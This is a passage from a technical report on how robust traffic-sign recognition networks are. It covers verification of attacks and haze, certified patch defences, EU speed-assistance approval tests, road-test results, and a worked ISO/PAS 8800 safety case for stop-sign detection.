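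The comparison with EfficientNetB0 probably makes the vote look better than it is. The team also tried a weighted vote that counts only each network's chosen label. EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total weight, so its choice always wins, and this weighted vote matches the network's results on unaltered images. Under the weaker PGD attack, however, the weighted vote scored 60.74 percent and the network alone scored 55.47 percent, probably because the team tested them on different altered images. If so, EfficientNetB0 would have scored 60.74 percent on the images used for the votes, and adding the other two networks gained only about 1.5 points.

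The three networks tend to misread the same images, even without an attack and despite their different designs. If their errors were independent, at least two of the three would misread an unaltered image 0.3 percent of the time. The plain majority vote was wrong in 2.1 percent of cases, seven times as often. All three networks were trained on the same pictures, and a washed-out sign is hard for any of them to read.

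If all three networks read the sign as 80, the system reports 80 whatever the weights are. An attacker can aim for this directly by running PGD on the weighted total instead of a single network. The paper describes no such attack, so 62 percent is not a worst-case figure.

### What a verifier proves

Attacks like PGD can show that a network fails, but if they find nothing, a failure may still exist. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 values. If each can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, the number of possible images has 1,289 digits. No test can try them all, but a verifier can reason about them together. Given a picture with the correct label y and a set of permitted changes, it tries to prove that

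f_y(x′) > f_c(x′) for every other label c and every picture x′ in the set,

where f_c is the network's score for label c. It either finds a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

The best current verifiers calculate bounds on what each part of the network can do, and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. Suppose the correct label's lead over its closest rival is a − b + 0.5, where a and b are the outputs of two neurons, and each equals p when p is positive and 0 otherwise. The permitted changes let p vary between −1 and 1. If the verifier considers a and b separately, each can be anything from 0 to 1, so the lead might be as low as −0.5 and the proof fails. The verifier then splits the problem into negative and positive values of p. If p is negative, both outputs are 0 and the lead is 0.5. If p is positive, both outputs equal p and cancel out, so the lead is still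 0.5. This proves that the label cannot change. But each split can double the work, and a large network may need a huge number of them.

### Haze and blur

Limits on individual pixel changes describe weather poorly. Haze changes almost every pixel a lot, but in a predictable way. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe it with the formula

x′ = (1 − ε)x + ε·C,

where C is the colour of the haze and ε its density, from 0 for clear air to 1 for a uniform blank. The verifier then has to consider only one unknown, ε, instead of thousands of separate pixel changes.

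The team trained six networks to distinguish seven German speed-limit signs in 32-by-32-pixel images. They tested each network against increasing levels of haze, blur and contrast change to find where it began to fail. They used formal proof only for haze, on the two simplest networks and 30 images of one type of sign. These two networks labelled 82 and 85 percent of unaltered signs correctly, while the most accurate of the six reached 99 percent. The team did not attempt a proof for blur because blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the weights change nonlinearly with the blur strength ε, which the verifier's linear constraints cannot express.

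For each of the 30 sign images, the verifier and the tests found the same haze limit. The proofs also showed that resistance to small pixel changes is a poor guide to resistance to haze. For one image, both networks had the same limit for pixel changes, about half a brightness step, but one tolerated haze up to a density of 0.45 and the other only up to 0.23.

A proof can be worth the effort because it can catch failures that testing misses. On a picture of a truck from another dataset, testing suggested that the network first failed at a haze density of 0.365, but the verifier found that it already called the truck a car at 0.072. The network was right again at 0.18. The tests missed the earlier failure because they halved the search range at each step and never tried such thin haze.

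Even a valid proof can be misleading. The two most accurate sign networks seemed almost immune to haze on 50 signs, because they classified even a blank, haze-coloured image as a 50 sign. A proof that haze never changes the classification of a 50 sign would then be correct, but a car using such a network might also detect a 50 limit in thick fog where there is no sign.

A proof of robustness to haze covers every density up to its limit, so it allows for haze that thins as the car gets closer. But the sign also grows and shifts in the image, so each frame needs its own proof.

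### Traffic signs in the verification contest

VNN-COMP, the annual contest for neural-network verifiers, has included traffic signs since 2023. In *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), Postovan and Eraşcu knew of only one earlier attempt to verify networks on traffic-sign data, and it used simpler networks and only part of the German benchmark. Postovan and Eraşcu built binarised networks, in which nearly all the weights are +1 or −1. Each of these weights needs only one bit, so 1.8 million weights fit into about 0.2 megabytes instead of 7, which suits a small in-car computer. According to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023), no tool from the 2022 contest could handle the resulting benchmark.

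The benchmark, which also appears in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), has three networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. They label between 82 and 96 percent of German signs correctly. For each network, the designers picked three images and five sizes of permitted change, from 1 to 15 brightness steps, for a total of 45 cases. A verifier has up to 480 seconds per case.

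In 2026, the contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases. The next best tool found 22 and the third found one. No tool proved a network safe in any of the cases. The table shows the winner's results on this and other image benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Input values that can vary | Cases | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Binarised sign classifiers | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
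| Small detector for Chinese signs | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO v2 detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG-16 classifier | 1–150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers with certified training | 3,072 or more | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Size alone does not explain the difference, since the winner solved every case for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. Binarised networks are hard to verify because their neurons jump between −1 and +1, and it is hard to put tight bounds on a jump. In 36 of the sign cases, though, a small change did alter the label, so no verifier could have proved the network robust.

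The YOLO result is relevant to hiding attacks because the verifier had to prove that at least one box would still report the right object under any permitted change. The detector was a cut-down, adversarially trained version for images of 52 by 52 pixels, which are far smaller than the images a car's detector works on.

Certified training makes proofs easier, but they can still take too long. α,β-CROWN failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds in 5 percent of 60,000 cases from six networks trained this way. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes 14,400 images in the 480 seconds allowed for verifying one sign image, so developers have to do the verification before the car goes on sale.

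Engineers also have to trust the verifier. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim of safety is much harder to check. Ladner and colleagues count one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from another established tool and 955 from an unfinished newcomer. In a benchmark of 200 cases from another type of image classifier, one tool reported proofs for all 200, while the winner reported 123. The first tool had given ten wrong answers elsewhere. The benchmark's designers had also removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, and those cases might have exposed false proofs. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

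### Guarantees against stickers

A sticker can turn white into black, which exceeds a limit of 15 brightness steps per pixel. Certified patch defences are instead designed for an attacker who can change pixels in any way, but only within one area of limited size. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, defends against such an attacker by covering parts of the image.

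The developer chooses a set of masks so that, wherever the sticker is, at least one mask hides all of it. The network classifies the sign once under each mask. If all the labels agree, the system accepts that label. If they disagree, the system takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds each of the other masks to it in turn. It outputs a minority label only if that label stays the same under all of these second masks. Otherwise, it outputs the majority label.

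The guarantee applies to any sign that the network reads correctly, without a sticker, under every pair of masks. If someone then adds a sticker, the mask that hides it still gives the correct label, alone or combined with any other mask. A correct minority label therefore passes the second round, while a wrong one fails because one of the second masks hides the sticker and produces the correct label. This argument does not depend on the sticker's design, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence.

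A developer can check this condition on test images and report the share of signs with a guarantee, but the car cannot check it for a sign that already has a sticker, because the condition concerns the clean sign. The method is also slow. With 36 masks, the first round alone takes 36 readings. Edge-TSR's classifier needs 20 milliseconds per reading, so unless the computer processes the readings in parallel, this round takes 0.72 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 10 metres.

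The limit on size and shape excludes many attacks that researchers have tried. The SIB stickers covered 20 to 25 percent of the sign, and masks large enough to hide them would also hide much of what identifies the sign. For two separate stickers, like the bars in the LAMDA test, the defence needs either one mask large enough to cover both or a method with more masks. The defence also protects only the classifier, so it does not help if the sticker stops the detector from finding the sign.

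This defence works better for stop signs than for speed-limit signs. An octagon with two small parts covered can still be recognised as a stop sign. But a mask over the first digit of a 35 sign leaves only the 5, so the network cannot distinguish 35 from 85. The sign then fails the condition and gets no guarantee. McAfee altered this same digit with its strip of tape.

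## The European approval test for speed-limit recognition

Carmakers need type approval, the official permission to market a model, to sell a car in the European Union. Approval does not require any of these defences, but it does include a test of whether the car displays the right speed limit. The test comes from the rules on intelligent speed assistance (ISA), a function that determines the limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or limits the car's speed. The test covers only signs that affect the speed limit, so a car can pass without recognising stop signs.

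The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes ISA compulsory in cars, vans, buses and lorries. The European Commission gives the starting dates as 6 July 2022 for new vehicle types and 7 July 2024 for all new vehicles. Drivers can always go faster than ISA suggests. They can also switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the technical requirements and tests.

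### When the sign and the map disagree

A manufacturer may use a camera, a digital map or both. In the regulation's preamble, the European Commission describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art. Under recital 4, a real sign with a number on it should always take precedence if the camera and map disagree. Recitals explain a regulation and do not bind manufacturers by themselves, but the tests partly enforce this one because they include signs missing from the car's map.

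The rule makes sense at roadworks, where a temporary 50 sign may stand on a road that the map lists as 100. However, it removes the safeguard that an up-to-date map would provide against altered signs. A car that follows recital 4 would accept McAfee's taped sign and display 85. Designers can still reject limits that do not exist in the country, which would stop an 85 in Britain but not a 30 altered to 80 in a country that uses both. The recital also refers to the actual presence of a real-world sign, so a car may ignore a projected sign if its software can distinguish the two.

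### How far a car travels in two seconds

The car has to determine the limit no later than 2.0 seconds after it passes the sign. The distance it covers in that time is its speed multiplied by two seconds:

- at 50 km/h: 13.9 m/s × 2.0 s = 27.8 metres
- at 130 km/h: 36.1 m/s × 2.0 s = 72.2 metres

Below 20 km/h, the car may instead take up to 10 metres.

The warning takes longer still. If a driver passes a 100 km/h sign at a steady 130 km/h, a car that warns with a light and a sound has another 1.5 seconds to flash the light, by which time it may be 126 metres past the sign. The sound has to start after 3 seconds of driving at 30 percent or more above the limit, so it may come 180 metres past the sign. If the driver exceeds the limit by less than that, the car can wait up to 6 seconds before sounding the warning.

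During the two seconds, the sign is already behind the front camera, so the computer can finish its work but gets no new pictures of the sign. The duty applies only if the car has an unobstructed view of the sign for at least one second, so it doesn't cover a sign that is visible for half a second between two lorries. At 30 frames per second, a one-second view gives 30 frames, which is more than enough for a vote over ten frames. In tests by Wang's team, the production cars that stored signs did so after seeing them for one second.

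Temporal aggregation is much better suited to this deadline than to a stop sign's, because the car can wait for the last and clearest frames instead of having to decide in time to brake. A sticker that only delays recognition until the final few metres would not make the car miss the deadline.

### Blocked cameras and question marks

If the car detects a failure that keeps ISA from meeting the requirements, it has to show a constant warning light. The Commission counts a blocked sensor, such as a camera covered in dirt, as a failure, but exempts temporary obstructions such as sun glare. If the car can't detect the fault while parked, it has to store the warning and show it again at every start until the fault is gone. The car gives no warning of a problem it doesn't detect, such as a film of dirt that blurs the digits without triggering the self-check.

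When the equipment works but has no limit to report, the car must give a different signal. It may also display an assumed limit, with a question mark shown prominently beside the number.

Neither signal helps when the car has read a sign wrongly. If it reads a 30 sign as 80, the driver sees an ordinary 80. The question mark shows that the car has no reading, whereas the uncertainty wrapper from Groß's team estimates how likely a reading is to be wrong. The Commission does not require such an estimate. Its road test even discourages caution, because it gives credit only for distance over which the car determines the correct limit. Taken literally, the rule scores a kilometre with a question mark the same as one with the wrong number.

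### Three placed signs and a 400-kilometre drive

The first test checks whether the car can read signs it has no other information about. A technical service, the laboratory that tests the car for the approval authority, selects at least three different signs with numbers on them, including electronic ones. It places them on a test track or a public road, and the car's map must not include their positions. On a public road, the signs must also differ from those normally there. A driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane and passes each sign at more than the speed shown, with only one sign in view at a time. The car passes the test if it displays every limit correctly within the two seconds allowed.

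With only three signs, a perfect result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent, as in the three-run sticker tests. The manufacturer submits documents for all the other numerical signs in the EU's catalogue. A similar test covers at least three signs that imply a limit without stating one, such as the sign for the end of a motorway.

The second main test is a drive of 400 km on public roads. Urban roads, rural roads and motorways (together with similar fast roads) must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15 percent of the distance must be in darkness. The technical service and the manufacturer can agree to stop after 300 km if the result has settled. The score is

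TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%,

where d_total is the distance on which a sign or a national rule set the limit, and d_correct is the part of it on which the car had the right one. The car needs at least 90 percent overall and at least 80 percent on each type of road.

A car can therefore have the wrong limit for 40 of the 400 km. Because the score is based on distance, a mistake on a short street lowers it very little. Suppose the route includes 100 km of urban roads and the car reads a 30 sign as 50 at the start of a 300-metre street. It could make this mistake on 66 such streets and still have the right limit for just over 80 percent of the urban distance. The size of the error doesn't affect the score, so reading 30 as 80 lowers the score no more than reading 30 as 40.

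The drive also reveals little about the camera. Most limits on the route are permanent, so a car with an accurate map could pass with a poor sign reader. The manufacturer agrees the outline of the route beforehand and can check the map along it. Only the placed signs show whether the car is reading signs or relying on its map, and there may be as few as three. Neither test shows how much the car gains from combining frames, since the examiners see only the final output.

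Some other requirements are stricter. The manufacturer must look for difficult situations in every member state and show how the car copes with them. It must also maintain the 90 percent performance for at least 14 years after it builds the car, and provide free map updates at least once a year for the first seven.

### Signs that the duty does not cover

The Commission limits the recognition duty to signs that follow national standards for design, size and position. The sign must have no significant damage "that materially affects" its appearance, such as fading, bending, cracking, vandalism or a loss of reflectivity. It must also not be even partly covered, such as by leaves, snow or dirt. The duty applies by day and night, but not in direct blinding sunlight or in weather that makes signs hard to see, such as fog, heavy rain or snow.

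These conditions exclude nearly everything that made networks fail in the earlier cases. A car could pass the approval test and still misread most signs in heavy rain. The RP2 stickers covered part of the sign, so a car that misread the sign would not breach the duty. McAfee's strip of tape is a less clear case because it changed very little of the sign, and a manufacturer and an approval authority could disagree about whether the damage was significant. The question does not arise in practice because the technical service has to use signs in good condition.

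In recital 6 of the rules, the Commission lists vandalised and manipulated signs, along with bad weather and misplaced signs, among the things that may cause ISA errors. It concludes that the driver is always responsible for obeying the law and calls ISA a "best-effort driver assistance system". Under recital 8, the requirements should not exceed what an average human driver can do.

There are good reasons for this limit. A car that only displays the speed limit and warns the driver does not speed up by itself, and a driver who sees 80 on the dashboard in a village can ignore it. Approval authorities in different countries also have to reach the same verdict on the same car, which is hard if each laboratory damages its signs differently. Signs can be bent, faded or sprayed in endless ways, so there is no obvious point at which to stop adding damaged signs to the test. Some would be unreadable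 to both people and machines, and road authorities can replace such signs more easily than carmakers can build systems to read them.

But the driver is a weaker safeguard when the car acts on the reading, as the Tesla did in McAfee's test. Many newer cars offer a similar function. The driver can still brake, but has to notice the error first, and has less reason to check the reading if it is usually right.

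Some tests with damaged signs would be repeatable, so the argument from repeatability does not rule them out. A laboratory can print a standard sticker or place a 5-centimetre strip of tape on a specified part of a digit, and another laboratory can copy it exactly. That would be easier to repeat than a 400-km drive through traffic. Manufacturers might then prepare their cars only for the standard stickers, so a pass would not prove that a car resists attacks in general, but the test would at least catch a car that a known strip of tape can fool. The Commission could also begin by publishing the results without setting a pass mark.

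The Commission requires manufacturers to describe, in confidence, how they prevent simple unauthorised changes to the ISA system, unless there is a second way to check that it works. This requirement covers tampering with the equipment in the car, not with signs beside the road.

### Three cars on British roads

Around the July 2024 deadline, Schwarzer, in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*, reported large differences in how well cars recognised signs, but this was a journalist's assessment without an error rate. In June 2026, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided better figures from driving three cars for just over 4,500 miles in total. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, describes Thatcham's two measures. One is the share of distance driven with the correct limit displayed, as in the EU test.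 The other is the share of limit changes that the car displayed correctly.

| Car | Correct by distance (%) | Correct at changes of limit (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| MG ZS | 91.3 | 74.3 |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98 | 82.6 |
| BMW i5 | 98.4 | 90.3 |

The Tesla's figures come from Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, so the cars did not lose marks for using the time the EU allows.

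Comparing the columns indicates how long the errors lasted. The BMW was wrong at 9.7 percent of changes but for only 1.6 percent of the distance. If each wrong display began at a change of limit, the average error covered about a sixth of the average distance between changes, compared with about a third for the MG. Either the BMW's errors fell mostly on short stretches or the car soon corrected itself. Short errors can still be serious, because a short stretch with its own limit is often a village, a school or a set of roadworks.

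The two columns differ much as success per frame and success per approach did in the sticker tests. Distance gives a long motorway far more weight than a village, while the count of changes weights each new limit equally. The count is closer to what a safety argument needs, but neither measure accounts for the size of an error, so the car with the fewest errors was not necessarily the safest. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually out by 10 mph, while the BMW's errors were much larger.

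All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Al-Ani wants manufacturers to filter these out, which looks like an easy improvement. The Tesla's camera also had trouble with LED signs, and the car struggled on rural roads, where he said its map data was poorer. Voting over more camera frames would not fix the map data.

Thatcham tested only one car of each model, on British roads, and the press reports do not give the number of speed-limit changes or separate figures for rain and darkness. Autocar reports that the three systems represent about 10 percent of the systems in new cars. The MG's 91.3 percent is just above the EU's threshold, but it comes from a different route, so it does not show whether the car would pass the official drive.

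A misread speed limit matters more when the car also drives. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that Tesla's supervised system frequently exceeded the limit in a Belgian evaluation. The evaluation did not test intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which may switch itself off while an automated system controls the speed. Approval of driverless vehicles therefore depends on other rules.

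### Euro NCAP's longer drive

Euro NCAP, an independent organisation that gives new cars safety ratings, cannot keep a car off the market, but manufacturers advertise its star ratings. Until 2025, it checked speed-limit displays on a route of about 100 km. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* explains that its test cars now carry lidar, radar and cameras to establish the true limits independently. The current rules are in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026).

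| | EU approval drive | Euro NCAP since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 400 km, or over 300 km if the result is stable | At least 2,000 km |
| Countries | No minimum number | Three to five |
| Driving in the dark | At least 15% | At least 10% |
| Motorways and similar roads | 25–50% | At least 60% |
| Correct by distance | At least 90% | More than 80% |
| Correct by event | Not measured | More than 80%, with a 10% tolerance |

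Euro NCAP's distance threshold is lower than the legal one, but its test includes harder limits, such as those that apply only in rain or at certain hours. In the EU test, a car that cannot take such conditions into account may assume the most common case, while Euro NCAP counts the limit that applies at the time. However, Euro NCAP's route has so much motorway that a car could score well by distance even if it were often wrong about limits in towns. If 70 percent of the route is motorway and the car is right on all of that but only half of the rest, it scores 85 percent.

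The event score makes up for this. An event is any change in the true limit or in the display, and the display has to change within two seconds before or after the true limit does. If a car reads an 80 from an advertisement and drops it 100 metres later, the distance score barely changes, but the error counts as an event because the display changed. No other measure in the two official tests would count such a brief false reading separately. Like the Commission, Euro NCAP does not test with altered signs.

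The event threshold has become less strict, or at least less clear. Euro NCAP's draft *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024) required more than 80 percent. The July 2026 version gives the requirement as "80 -10%", which probably means that 70 percent is enough. On Thatcham's figures, the MG would pass at 70 percent and fail at 80. Al-Ani suggested a minimum of 90 percent, which only the BMW reached. The event score also includes only the kinds of limit the manufacturer claims its system can handle.

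Longer routes make the results more precise. Euro NCAP expects thousands of test points per car. With 1,000 independent events, a measured accuracy of 90 percent would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, which is enough to tell a good system from a mediocre one. Signs along the same road tend to be alike, so the real margin is wider. In its protocol for lorries, Euro NCAP (2025) states that its test is meant only as an independent check on what the manufacturer submits, not as statistically significant evidence for the whole of Europe.

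The points system gives more weight to using the limit than to reading it correctly. A car can earn 4 points for accuracy and 8 for a cruise control that adopts the displayed limit, with or without the driver's confirmation. This encourages manufacturers to link sign recognition to cruise control, the link that caused a car to accelerate after misreading a sign in McAfee's test. The link may well save lives if the readings are good, since a car that keeps to the limit is safer than one that only displays it. But it also makes each mistake more dangerous, and a car that is wrong at more than one in five limit changes can still earn all 8 points if its cruise control works as specified.

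### The review due in 2027

*Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020), part of the 2019 regulation, requires the Commission to evaluate the accuracy and error rate of ISA under real driving conditions and to report to the European Parliament and the Council by 7 July 2027. The Commission may also propose new legislation. In its *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026), published in February, it confirmed that it would evaluate the regulation's safety measures in 2027 and called drivers' acceptance of such systems key to their success.

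The Commission also set an earlier deadline, 31 December 2025, for comparing the different kinds of warning. For this comparison, manufacturers must report how much of the time or distance drivers travel with ISA on, how often they override the limit, and how long they wait before switching the system off. These figures could show that drivers are losing patience with ISA, but not whether the displayed limit was wrong. To measure the error rate, the Commission will need road measurements with an independent record of the true limit at each change.

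## A worked safety case for stop-sign detection under ISO/PAS 8800

The European approval test measures how often a finished car displays the right speed limit. The builder of a safety case starts earlier, by deciding how often a car may miss a sign, and must then argue from evidence that it will do no worse. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through such an argument for a network that detects stop signs. He specialises in safety cases at the University of York, and the British standards body BSI published the example.

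The safety case illustrates a method and does not describe a car on sale. But developers may well copy its structure, so it is worth checking whether each step follows from the one before.

### Four standards and the law behind them

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera or a programming error. Engineers work out which hazards a fault could cause, set safety goals and add measures against failures that would violate those goals.

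ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are not good enough. ISO (2022) distinguishes gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included, from limits in performance, such as a camera with too short a range. Either can be harmless until a triggering condition, such as fog, makes it dangerous. The manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion, for instance a maximum number of incidents per hour, and a validation target, the test result that would be evidence that the criterion is met.

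ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. Engineers list the threats to a vehicle, rate how feasible and harmful each would be, and decide how to respond to each.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the first two standards to AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that AI is changing too fast, and its uses differ too much, for detailed requirements on products or processes, so it gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It covers data, design, testing and monitoring in use, but leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. A proposal for a fuller series followed in March, with general requirements in ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026). Work on a separate report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), began in June.

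None of the four is binding by itself. The legal duty to address attacks comes from *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In countries that apply it, a manufacturer must assess the cyber risks to a vehicle type, reduce them and test the measures before getting type approval. The regulation mentions ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and the forerunner of ISO 21448 only in a footnote, as examples of what assessors should know. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, the official interpretation document also refers to ISO/SAE 21434, which gives that standard more weight. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, suggests using it to manage suppliers. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then convince the authority that it is adequate.

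The EU rules for driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require evidence that perception is adequately robust to faulty sensor data and adverse conditions, but they set no numerical threshold. The UN regulation on automated driving adopted in June 2026 is built around a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers may therefore have a legal duty to write a safety case even though ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary.

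### From missed signs to frames

In Hawkins's example, the software first cleans up each camera image and rejects any that are too dark or noisy. A detector then finds the signs and a classifier names them. The results go into an object database, which tracks each sign, estimates its position and discards entries when it is full. Separate software uses the database to decide what the car does.

The argument starts with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs it will encounter over that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The system architect then decides in how many frames the detector must find a sign before the car responds. The car's top speed and its braking on a poor road surface determine how far away it must detect the sign. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

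- SR1: the network must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, the network must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- SR3: the system must place a stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

He does not give the permitted number of misses, the expected number of stop signs or the number of frames the car needs, so readers cannot check whether 95 percent follows from them.

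The 80-metre figure is easier to check. A car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, can stop within that distance from 79 km/h if it starts braking at once. On ice, where it might manage only 1 metre per second squared, it would need about 96 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The operational design domain would have to exclude ice, or the car would have to drive more slowly on it.

### Nine missed frames or one missed sign

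At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a camera running at 30 frames per second takes

(80 / 13.9) × 30 ≈ 173 frames

over the last 80 metres. SR1 allows the network to miss the sign in 5 percent of them, or about nine. If no approach had more than nine misses, this would be a very strict requirement. Even nine in a row last only 0.3 seconds, in which the car travels about 4 metres.

But SR1 sets a percentage of frames without specifying how the misses may be distributed among signs. Suppose a car passes 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one of them. The table shows three ways its network could miss 5 percent of frames.

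| Distribution of the missed frames | Signs missed in every frame, per 1,000 miles |
|---|---:|
| Evenly over all approaches | 0 |
| One sign in 100 missed in every frame, the other misses spread evenly | 5 |
| One sign in 20 missed in every frame | 25 |

All three networks meet SR1, but only the first stays within the limit of one missed sign. The Fraunhofer study of voting found that errors cluster in difficult approaches, so that network is the least realistic of the three.

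To show with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses at most one sign in 500, the developers would need to test it on about 1,500 different signs without a miss, however many frames they have of each.

A requirement on whole approaches would fit the hazard better. For example, at least 99.8 percent of stop signs could be required to be in the object database by the time the car is 40 metres away. Gentle braking from 50 km/h takes 32 metres, which leaves just over half a second for the decision. The requirement would also exclude the last 32 metres, which supply about 69 of the 173 frames but come too late for gentle braking. It would apply to the combined result of the network, tracker and voting rule, so the developers would have to test them together.

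### A false stop sign every three seconds

SR2 is ambiguous. It could mean that the network must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99 percent of frames. It could also mean that the network must never report a false stop sign with more than 99 percent confidence, which would allow any number of false reports at 98 percent. The first reading makes more sense as a safety requirement.

SR2 allows false detections in up to 1 percent of frames. At 30 frames per second, that is up to 1,080 an hour. A car that braked for each one would be unusable and would endanger the traffic behind it, so SR2 is reasonable only if the software after the network removes nearly all of these false detections.

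Suppose the car responds only if the network detects the sign in at least six of the last ten frames. If false detections were independent, the chance of six or more in any ten frames would be about 2 in 10 billion, so a false stop would happen at most about once in 45,000 hours of driving. But if the network mistakes certain advertisements for stop signs for as long as they are in view, the errors come in long runs. One percent of the frames in an hour is 36 seconds of video, enough for 12 false signs lasting three seconds each, and the car would respond to all of them.

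Changing the voting rule also changes the risk. If an update made the car respond to two detections in three frames, there would be about 20 false stops an hour, even if errors were independent. The network would be unchanged and would still meet SR2. The safety case therefore has to include the voting rule and evidence about how long errors last, and the developers have to review the argument whenever either changes.

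Hawkins recognises that other information can help. For example, a system might use the car's GPS position to estimate how likely a stop sign is there. This would remove many false signs that pass a vote, as long as the map is up to date.

### One score for three requirements

Hawkins next replaces the three requirements with one that developers can use when training a network: its mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs must be at least 0.90. He notes that developers have to justify this threshold by showing that it satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3. Showing this would be difficult.

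A detector that finds 90 percent of stop signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90. It meets the new requirement but misses twice as many signs as SR1 allows. A detector that finds every sign, but with a tenth of its detections false at every confidence threshold, has the same score. Whether it meets SR2 depends on how many test images contain no stop sign.

Position is a bigger problem. The usual minimum overlap is 50 percent, so a box with the right centre but half the correct area just passes. If the system estimates distance from the sign's width, it would place a sign 80 metres away at 113 metres, an error of 33 metres where SR3 allows 1.2. Staying within 1.2 metres at that range requires an overlap of about 97 percent. With the Qualcomm camera, the sign would be about 25 pixels wide at 80 metres, and making the box one pixel too narrow would shift the estimate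 by more than 3 metres. The car would probably need several frames, a map or another sensor to meet SR3 at that distance.

Hawkins does not specify the minimum overlap. He proposes calculating distances from the video to show that a box with too little overlap also violates SR3. But the argument depends on the converse, that a box with enough overlap never violates SR3.

### Six features and 1,728 combinations

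The network must also reach an mAP of 0.90 under all the conditions in this table.

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign covered | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

This is a demanding target. Even on city streets, Edge-TSR reached only 0.73 for all types of sign together.

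Hawkins derives five requirements for the data. The images must resemble those from the car's own camera and contain only signs used on British roads. Each hand-drawn box must enclose the whole sign, even if something covers part of it. The data must include the same number of samples of every sign in the British regulations, and samples of every viable combination of the six features.

The table gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, though some are impossible. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads in 43 classes, or about 1,200 per class. An average class therefore has less than one image per combination, even before the developers set aside a fifth of the images for internal testing. The developers found too few images with heavy rain and added artificial images, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. People then checked a random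 sample. If the developers use the same generator for training and verification, the network may do well on the generator's artificial rain but worse in real rain.

The description of the data matches the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. If that is the source, its cropped daytime pictures provide little evidence that a network can find a sign on a dark street. An average class would also contain only about 40 physical signs. Even if a network detected 40 out of 40 different stop signs, its true miss rate could be as high as 7 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is worse than the one sign in 20 in the earlier example.

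Hawkins's checks on the data are looser than his requirements. The developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit images to balance the numbers. But British regulations define far more than 43 signs, so the data cannot contain the same number of samples of each. This matters little for stop signs, but in a real safety case the developers would have to change the requirement or record that the data do not meet it.

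### Choosing a network and finding its fog limit

The developers start with a YOLO detector used in an autonomous truck, because retraining an existing network takes less time and data than training one from scratch. They train many candidates and keep those that meet the mAP requirement under the specified conditions. They then choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections, considering how each type of error in a single frame would affect the vehicle.

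The network that performs best on single frames may not perform best after a vote across consecutive frames. Suppose one candidate makes isolated errors in 5 percent of frames and another makes errors in 3 percent, all in long runs. The second has fewer errors per frame, but a vote would correct nearly all of the first one's errors and hardly any of the second's. The developers could compare the candidates on video of whole approaches to a sign, but the German images in the example do not seem to provide this.

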